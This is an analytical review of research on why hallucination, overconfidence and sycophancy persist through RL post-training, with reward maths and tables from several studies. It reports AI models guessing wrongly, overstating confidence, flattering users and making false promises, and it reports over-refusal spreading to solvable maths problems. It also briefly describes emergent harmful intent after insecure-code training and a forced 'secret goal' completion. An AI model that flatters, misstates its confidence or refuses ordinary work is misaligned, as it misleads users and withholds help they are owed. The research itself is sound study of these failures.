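Many graders score abstaining no higher than answering wrongly. If a right answer scores 1 and both wrong answers and abstentions score 0, a guess that is right 20% of the time earns 0.2 on average, while an abstention earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a rule, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Hallucination then survives because it raises average reward, rather than through inertia from pretraining.

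When the reward favours guessing, a KL penalty would instead limit hallucination, because it preserves some of the reference model's abstentions. For example, if the reference model abstains 1% of the time and guessing earns 0.2 more reward than abstaining, training with β = 0.1 cuts abstention to 0.14%. A weaker penalty would cut it further, and the model would hallucinate more.

To change the incentive, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then scores $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. With a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points, and a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 on average.

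The table shows how often the best policy would abstain on such questions, starting from a reference that abstains 1% of the time.

| Points deducted for an error | Confidence needed to answer | Average score of a 20% guess | Abstains at β = 0.1 | Abstains at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.2 | 0.14% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | 80% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | Almost always | 8% |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 | Almost always | 92% |

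At β = 1, a model could keep guessing even if each guess lowered its score by more than 2 points on average. At the much smaller values of β used in most recent recipes, the scoring rule would determine whether the model guesses.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which an abstention may still score below a fair answer containing errors. This is indirect evidence about training, because even if developers choose recipes that do well on benchmarks, a reward model trained on human preferences could still penalise errors. The link is much closer when the reward comes from a program that checks answers, since that program usually applies the same rule as the benchmarks. Experiments that change the reward provide better evidence.

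### Changing the reward for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two scoring rules in *TruthRL*. One gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so abstaining scored the same as being wrong. The other gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They trained models using GRPO with a KL penalty on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives averages over the four sets when the models had no documents to consult.

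| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Abstaining scores the same as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Abstaining scores more than an error | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Abstaining scores the same as an error | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
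| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Abstaining scores more than an error | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Starting from the same model, the scoring rule determined whether hallucination rose or fell. When abstaining scored no better than an error, abstentions nearly disappeared and wrong answers rose by about 10 percentage points. When abstaining scored better than an error, wrong answers fell by more than half, while accuracy dropped by about 1 point for Llama and about 4 for Qwen.

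The score for abstaining mattered too. In a version of the experiment with documents to consult, Wei and colleagues gave abstentions −0.5, 0 or +0.5 points, which made answering worthwhile above a confidence of 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. As the score rose, Llama's abstentions on CRAG rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. If hallucination were an inherited habit that resisted training, it would not respond this readily to changes in the reward.

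When Wei and colleagues replaced their usual language-model judge with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model lost the habit of answering and abstained on nearly every question. A checker that fails to recognise differently worded correct answers makes answering likely to earn less reward than abstaining, which would explain the result.

The comparison also shows how guessing can spread to questions the model has no chance of getting right. GRPO makes no update when every answer in a group earns the same reward, so a rule that scores errors and abstentions equally discourages abstaining only in groups that contain a correct answer. The model learns to guess on those questions, then also guesses on ones it can't answer. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with this rule was wrong nearly 100% of the time. The model trained with the three-level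 reward was wrong 15.5% of the time and abstained on the rest.

These runs did not vary β, so they can't show how much the KL penalty slowed either change, only that it was too weak to prevent them. The starting models had already been fine-tuned, so their 15% abstention rate was not simply a product of pretraining.

### Scoring stated confidence

A model can also hallucinate less harmfully by giving its best guess and admitting that it is unsure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state a confidence, $q$, between 0 and 1 along with each answer, and used the reward

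$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. A 20% guess earns 0.04 with an honest confidence and −0.6 with a claim of certainty. Since $p^2$ is never negative, the model has no reason to stop answering, so this reward tests overconfidence but not abstention.

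Damani and colleagues applied RL to the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, with no KL penalty. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. The table shows calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect. The last two columns show averages over six unrelated sets of questions.

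| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

For the model trained on correctness alone, accuracy and calibration error add up to about 1 in both settings, as we would expect if it claims near-certainty about everything. The base model's sum is about 0.93, so the overconfidence existed before RL and grew slightly during it. HotpotQA calibration improved only because more of the confident answers were right.

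Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward for correctness alone and asked for its confidence only when they tested it. The model stayed overconfident because the reward never scored its confidence. A KL penalty can't have been responsible, since its coefficient, β, was zero. When the reward did score confidence, calibration error on HotpotQA fell almost to zero. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, reducing its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

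The remaining error of 0.21 on other questions is harder to interpret. The model may have kept some inherited overconfidence on unfamiliar material, or it may be worse at estimating its accuracy there.

### RL on mathematics and unanswerable questions

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) most clearly shows the effect of leaving unanswerable questions out of training. Shi and colleagues trained four Qwen and Llama models on competition mathematics for 200 steps of PPO with β = 0.001. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A correct solution earned 1 point, while an error or a refusal earned nothing.

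All four models refused fewer unanswerable questions after RL. On a set of word problems written to be unanswerable, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct refused 30% before RL and 8% afterwards. The other three refused 1% or fewer after RL.

Shi and colleagues then replaced some of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned the point. They used another model, o3-mini, to create these versions by deleting key information, making it ambiguous or introducing a contradiction. With 10% of the training problems replaced, three of the models refused most unanswerable questions.

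| Model | Refusals after ordinary RL | Refusals after RL with 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% | 4% |

The penalty was the same in every run, so it does not explain the difference. At β = 0.001, a reward of 0.007 for refusing would be enough to make a model that initially answered 99.9% of unanswerable questions refuse half of them, and the reward here was one point. The two instruction-tuned 7B and 8B models often reached their final refusal rates within 50 steps, which suggests that their habit of answering was not deeply fixed.

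The smallest model is an exception. It answered almost every unanswerable question when these made up 10% of training, but refused about 90% of them when they made up 30%. At 10%, it would have attempted roughly 20,000 unanswerable problems over the run. If it almost never tried refusing, it had few refusals to learn from, and the run may have ended before refusals became common. Its invented answers are therefore the best candidate here for a habit that survived because training was too short. Training the 10% version for longer would test this.

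Shi and colleagues count a response as a refusal only if the answer box contains the exact phrase "I don't know", so a model that instead explained why the problem had no solution would get no credit. About 13% of o3-mini's modifications also failed a manual check, so training sometimes rewarded refusing a solvable problem.

Accuracy on answerable mathematics usually fell by 5 points or less, and by 10 at most. Training on unanswerable maths also raised Qwen2.5 7B's refusals of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, from 1% to 94%. The model may have learned to recognise such questions, or it may have started refusing factual questions in general. The answerable tests were all mathematical, so they can't distinguish between the two. Wei and colleagues saw excessive refusals spread from factual questions to maths. After SFT had taught Llama to say "I don't know"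 to factual questions beyond its knowledge, it refused 91% of a set of school maths problems, although the original model had solved 83% of them.

### Hallucination in 2026 system cards

Developers publish test results for new models in system cards. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model answered 12.1% of them incorrectly, the lowest rate among the models compared, expressed uncertainty on 55.2%, and answered the remaining third or so correctly. When it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than expressing uncertainty 18% of the time.

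Facts recorded in only one language resemble the rare facts in Kalai and colleagues' theorem, which a calibrated base model would often get wrong. A finished model that mostly says it is unsure about them behaves very differently from that base model. Mythos Preview correctly answered 70.2% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA Verified, but this figure alone doesn't show how many of the rest it got wrong and how many it declined to answer.

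Hallucination does not necessarily fall with each release. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions when neither can look anything up. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would rank Mythos 5.1 higher, which is the problem Kalai and colleagues describe. Anthropic describes the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 on hallucination.

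Hallucination rates can therefore move in either direction between versions, but these results alone can't explain why.

### The best explanation for each kind of hallucination

| Kind of hallucination | What the model inherits | Best-supported reason that it survives RL |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guesses about facts it half knows | Missing knowledge and a low rate of abstaining | The reward favours guessing |
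| Wrong guesses about facts it can't get right | The same | The model learns to guess on other questions |
| Invented answers to unanswerable questions | A tendency to answer | Training leaves such questions out and rewards attempts at others |
| Overstated confidence | Overconfidence in the base model | The reward does not score confidence |
| Falsehoods copied from training text | The falsehoods themselves | Unclear |

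Invented answers and overstated confidence can meet the definition of persistence, because they remain when training doesn't test them. But both grew during RL in these experiments, which inheritance alone would not explain. When the model guesses wrong, pretraining explains why it doesn't know the answer, and the scoring rule better explains why it still gives one.

Falsehoods copied from the pretraining data could come closest to surviving through inertia alone, since a grader with the correct answers would penalise them. Kalai and colleagues note that later training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Rarer falsehoods may survive because no training question concerns them, but none of these experiments measured that.

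None of them varied β while measuring abstention either, which would test the KL explanation directly. Suppose a model abstains 15% of the time before RL on questions where its guesses are right 20% of the time. If errors and abstentions both score 0, raising β from 0.1 to 1 should raise its final abstention rate from 2% to 13%. If errors lose a point instead, the same change should lower the rate from 99% to 24%, and only then would the penalty be preserving hallucination.

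## Persona habits and sycophancy

A persona habit is a stable pattern in how a model describes itself, its tone, or how it responds to people. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business once falsely told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Other examples are claiming to be another company's assistant, overusing a turn of phrase, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy.

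The developer found that a reward caused one of the strangest of these habits. Inheritance from pretraining seems the obvious explanation for such habits, because the people in pretraining text have clothes, moods and favourite phrases.

### The persona selection model

The vending machine example comes from Marks, Lindsey and Olah's essay *The Persona Selection Model* (Anthropic, 2026). They reason that predicting a speech or a forum argument requires some model of the person speaking, so a base model learns to simulate many characters, both real and fictional. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. They credit earlier writers with the idea.

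On this account, training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. The strictest version treats each training example as evidence about which character is speaking, much as the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty treats reward as evidence about answers. Marks and colleagues think this version is probably too strong.

The account predicts that inherited habits will resemble things that people or characters in the pretraining text do. It also predicts that these habits will change in groups, because training selects a whole character. Experiments on insecure code support the second prediction. Models trained to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it went on to express a desire to harm people. Writing such code seems malicious only when nobody asked for it, and training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly requested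 insecure code.

For the first prediction, Marks and colleagues describe starting Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a standard goal in stories about AI takeover. It is hard to see how any post-training reward could have taught that. But the phrase forced the model to name some secret goal, so the example shows where that goal came from without showing that the model has a standing habit.

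Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or rudeness. Adding such a direction while the model writes makes the trait stronger. In OLMo 3 7B, usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions extracted early in pretraining still worked on the finished model. These directions therefore survive post-training, but this does not show how often the finished model displays the traits unprompted.

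One weakness of the persona account is that it can fit many different observations. When a model miscounts the letters in a word, for example, Marks and colleagues attribute the error to the network's limited ability to portray a competent Assistant. They may be right, but such explanations make the account harder to refute.

They also report a result that counts against the strictest version of this view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability question and a script for poisoning a city's water. The model completed the message with the harmless outcome 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Its base model usually gave the two outcomes of such flips about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions even for the user's text.

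It is unclear whether the account will hold under long RL. Networks can learn to play Go through RL without any human examples, so RL can produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from a pretrained character. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could do this in language models too. They have the impression that the account did not become less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they report no measurements. The LessWrong version, *The persona selection model*, lists the effect of further scaling as a question for future research.

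### Habits that graders ignore

When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A grader that checks facts about sugar would not deduct anything for this wording. The habit then loses no reward (c = 0), so neither a small β nor a long run creates pressure to remove it. Habits that graders ignore should therefore survive most easily, although their frequency may drift during training. They don't count as persistent in the strict sense, because training on reward alone, without the KL penalty, would also leave them in place.

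The blazer example is different because a grader would probably penalise a false promise to deliver something in person if it saw one. The habit could still survive if few training prompts gave the model a chance to make such a promise.

Reward may also contribute to a human-like manner. In *The persona selection model*, a shorter version of the essay, Anthropic says that it trains Claude to respond warmly, so warmth could be both inherited from pretraining and rewarded. Distress is harder to explain by reward. Marks and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that it reasoned worse when it did. If panic also lowers reward during training, it would be a good candidate for a trait that persists through RL, but confirming this would require comparing how often it occurs before and after RL.

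There is much less evidence about models that claim to be another company's assistant. Marks and colleagues say only that information about earlier chatbots in the pretraining text seems to influence the personas of current assistants. A model trained on many conversations with ChatGPT might predict that an AI assistant asked for its name would say "ChatGPT". Developers also use other models' answers for SFT, which could teach the same mistake after pretraining. Researchers can't attribute the mistake to pretraining until they separate its effect from that of SFT.

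### Habits that come with a rewarded character

A habit can survive a direct penalty if it belongs to a character that the reward favours. Suppose a reference model answers as a warm character half the time and as a dry one otherwise. The warm character uses a stock phrase in 60% of its answers and the dry one never uses it, so the phrase appears in 30% of all answers. The reward adds 0.3 for warmth and deducts 0.05 for the phrase.

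If training can change only the balance between the two characters, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 is warm 94% of the time and uses the phrase in 56% of its answers, so the phrase becomes more common even though it lowers reward. If training could also change how often the warm character uses the phrase, the optimal frequency would be 45%.

With a weaker penalty (β = 0.01), the phrase's frequency rises to 60% if training cannot change it separately from the character, but falls to 1% if training can. Lowering β therefore removes a habit that persists only because of the penalty, but not one that is tied to a rewarded character.

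The experiment with Alice and Bob showed a related effect, in which rewarding Alice's correct answers also spread her refusals. But those refusals never lowered the training reward, so the experiment did not test whether they could persist if they did. A large network might also learn to separate a phrase from a tone if training ran long enough.

### Early disputes about sycophancy

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested whether models agree with a user's opinions. Their prompts introduced a user who stated a view, then asked the model to choose between two positions on the same question. Larger models agreed with the user much more often. The amount of RL from human feedback made little difference, and even models with no such training tended to agree with the user, which suggested that sycophancy came from pretraining.

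*OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a 2023 post by nostalgebraist, reports a different result for OpenAI's models. On questions about language research, the base model davinci favoured the user's view 53.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Larger base models were no more sycophantic, but text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which had further training, clearly were. One of the 2022 paper's authors suggested that the two studies might have scored answers differently, but changing the scoring method made little difference. Another reader suggested that the result depends on the pretraining text and the prompt, since people mostly agree with each other on some websites and mostly argue on others.

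*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found evidence that human feedback rewards sycophancy. All five assistants it tested were sycophantic in open-ended writing tasks. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. If human feedback does reward sycophancy, RL could increase it even without inertia from pretraining.

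### Two kinds of sycophancy

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this disagreement. The study tested 13 versions of models from five lineages, including each lineage's base model, and distinguished deferring to a claim in the prompt from giving way when a user objects to an answer.

One test of sycophancy puts a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. It measures the model's lead, which is the log-probability of its original answer minus that of the named answer, with and without the sentence. The model switches to the named answer only if the sentence removes its whole lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a post-trained model has a lead of 4. If the sentence reduces both leads by 2, only the base model changes its answer, although both models moved equally.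 In the experiment, post-training increased leads by a factor of roughly 2 to 20, so counting changed answers can make a model look less sycophantic when it is only more confident.

Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt to some extent, and gave a professor's claim more weight than one from an unreliable stranger. Yao and colleagues checked ten such comparisons across four datasets and five pairs of base and finished models. The direction was the same in the base and finished models in 196 of 200 cases, which is good evidence that the ranking of sources comes from pretraining. But the base models' deference was weak. Merely mentioning that B was an option had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement, so some of the apparent deference is a tendency to repeat a letter that has just appeared.

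Yao and colleagues measured the second kind by letting the model answer and then replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They sorted the questions into five groups by how confident each model had been. Base models gave up a correct answer at most 20% of the time in nearly every group. Post-trained models did so more often than their base models at every level of confidence, and their rate on the answers they were most confident in ranged from 6% to 52%. This kind of sycophancy seems to arise mainly after pretraining, although the comparison leaves out one of the four base models, which stopped giving usable answers in conversation.

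### Which stage adds sycophancy?

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer under increasingly forceful rebuttals, how often it agrees with a stated opinion, and how often it validates users or avoids challenging them when giving personal advice.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
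|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Abandons a correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Abandons a correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Agrees with an opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Agrees with an opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
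| Validates the user | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Validates the user | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Validates the user | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT establish most sycophancy, because each SFT model already had at least 92% of the score it had after preference training. This is convincing for validation, which rose sharply during SFT in all three models. For opinions, the percentage is misleading because a neutral model would score 50%. Measured from that baseline, OLMo 3's tendency to agree after SFT was only 68% of its final level.

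OLMo 3's largest increase on opinions, 11.7 percentage points, came in the last stage, RL with automatically checked answers. A reward for correct answers has no obvious connection to political or philosophical opinions, so this increase may be a side effect.

The base models' high rate of abandoning correct answers conflicts with the low rate Yao and colleagues found. This test used rebuttals with arguments and citations, and had another model judge free-form answers. Yao and colleagues objected without giving reasons and read the probabilities of the answer letters. A base model's behaviour in conversation evidently depends a lot on how researchers test it.

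In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that preference training had a much larger effect. They challenged OLMo 3 7B's correct answers to multiple-choice questions with 11 different objections. The model gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate remained stable through the final RL stage. In Tülu 3, the rate fell slightly after DPO. Yao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also found that DPO reduced this behaviour in Tülu 3, so the effect of preference training depends on the recipe.

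Blank and colleagues then looked for the cause in OLMo 3's preference data, much of which paired a preferred answer from Qwen3-32B with a rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to objections. Training the SFT model on these pairs alone raised the rate to 35%. Training the same SFT model with the labels reversed, so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, lowered the rate to 0.6%.

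The preference data contained no obvious examples of the habit. Only 4% of it was longer conversations, and a search found just 11 examples in which the user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. Reading the data for bad examples would therefore not have revealed the problem.

### How a slight preference can have a large effect

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three human preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. This weakens the claim that people generally reward flattery, but RL can amplify even a slight preference.

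Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference in their rewards. If people chose the agreeing answer 52.5% of the time, its reward would be 0.1 higher. At β = 0.05, that difference would raise agreement from 30% to 76% if nothing else affected the reward.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the formula for the penalised optimum to sycophancy. They show that the change in how often a model agrees with a false belief contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the reference model agrees. They argue that this factor effectively eliminates the increase if the reference model almost never agrees, but their argument holds only when the reward difference is small relative to β. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.05 would raise agreement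 from 1% to 1.6%, but an advantage of 0.5 would raise it to 60%.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which users found excessively flattering, fits this explanation. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, the company blamed a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which had weakened the influence of other rewards that had kept sycophancy under control. OpenAI returned to an earlier version within days.

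### Where the goblins came from

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The pretraining text contains many mentions of goblins, so the habit could easily have been mistaken for one learned in pretraining.

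The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses using ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose and whose instructions asked for playful language. These made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so a Nerdy response contained on average about 78 times as many mentions as a response without it.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with these words higher. The developers had meant to reward a playful style, but they had also rewarded particular words.

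The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings. For a rare word, an equal proportional rise means an equal rise in log-odds. Going from 1% to 3% and going from 0.01% to 0.03% both add about 1.1. We would expect the similar rises if training had strengthened a single tendency that both kinds of prompt share.

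Later training could reinforce the habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which RL rewards a style, the model's answers contain more of the favoured words, and those answers become SFT data. The company found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. The habit began with rewards in an earlier model, and GPT-5.5 probably inherited part of it through SFT, not pretraining.

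OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that OpenAI instead instructed its coding tool, Codex, not to mention the creatures unless they were clearly relevant, and that this instruction appeared twice in the prompt. Such an instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the network.

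Pretraining may still have influenced which words the model favoured. RL can only reinforce words the model already uses, and perhaps nerdy, playful characters in ordinary text mention goblins more than most people do. OpenAI did not report testing this.

### Applying the four tests

The table shows how far these studies have run the four tests for inheritance on each habit.

| Habit | Lower β | More training steps | Different pretraining data | Different reward |
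|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking as if human | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Claiming to be another assistant | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Agreeing with a claim or opinion in the prompt | Not run | Perez and colleagues found little change during RL | Not run; several base models already showed it | Not run |
| Giving in to objections | Not run | Not run; only comparisons between stages | Not run | Reversing DPO labels cut it from 35% to 0.6% |
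| Mentioning goblins | Not run | It rose during RL | Not run | OpenAI removed the reward but changed other things too |

The clearest result comes from reversing the labels, although that experiment used DPO, which is not on-policy RL. Training on the reversed labels nearly eliminated the habit, so it was not fixed in that model. Mentions of goblins rose during RL, and creature words received higher scores, which suggests that the reward caused the rise. But OpenAI removed the reward, filtered the data and retired the personality, so a later fall would not show which change was responsible.

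Agreement with opinions in the prompt is the best candidate for a habit inherited from pretraining. It appears in several base models, and in one early study RL barely changed it. The KL penalty may have preserved the habit, but we would expect the same result if the reward barely depended on agreement. Lowering the penalty's coefficient, β, would help to distinguish these explanations.

For the first two habits, changing the pretraining data is the most useful first step. *Alignment Pretraining* showed that synthetic documents about AI can change how a finished assistant behaves, and developers could use the same method to change how an assistant describes itself. To study mistaken identity, they could remove other assistants' names from the pretraining text of one model and from the SFT data of another, then ask both models who made them.
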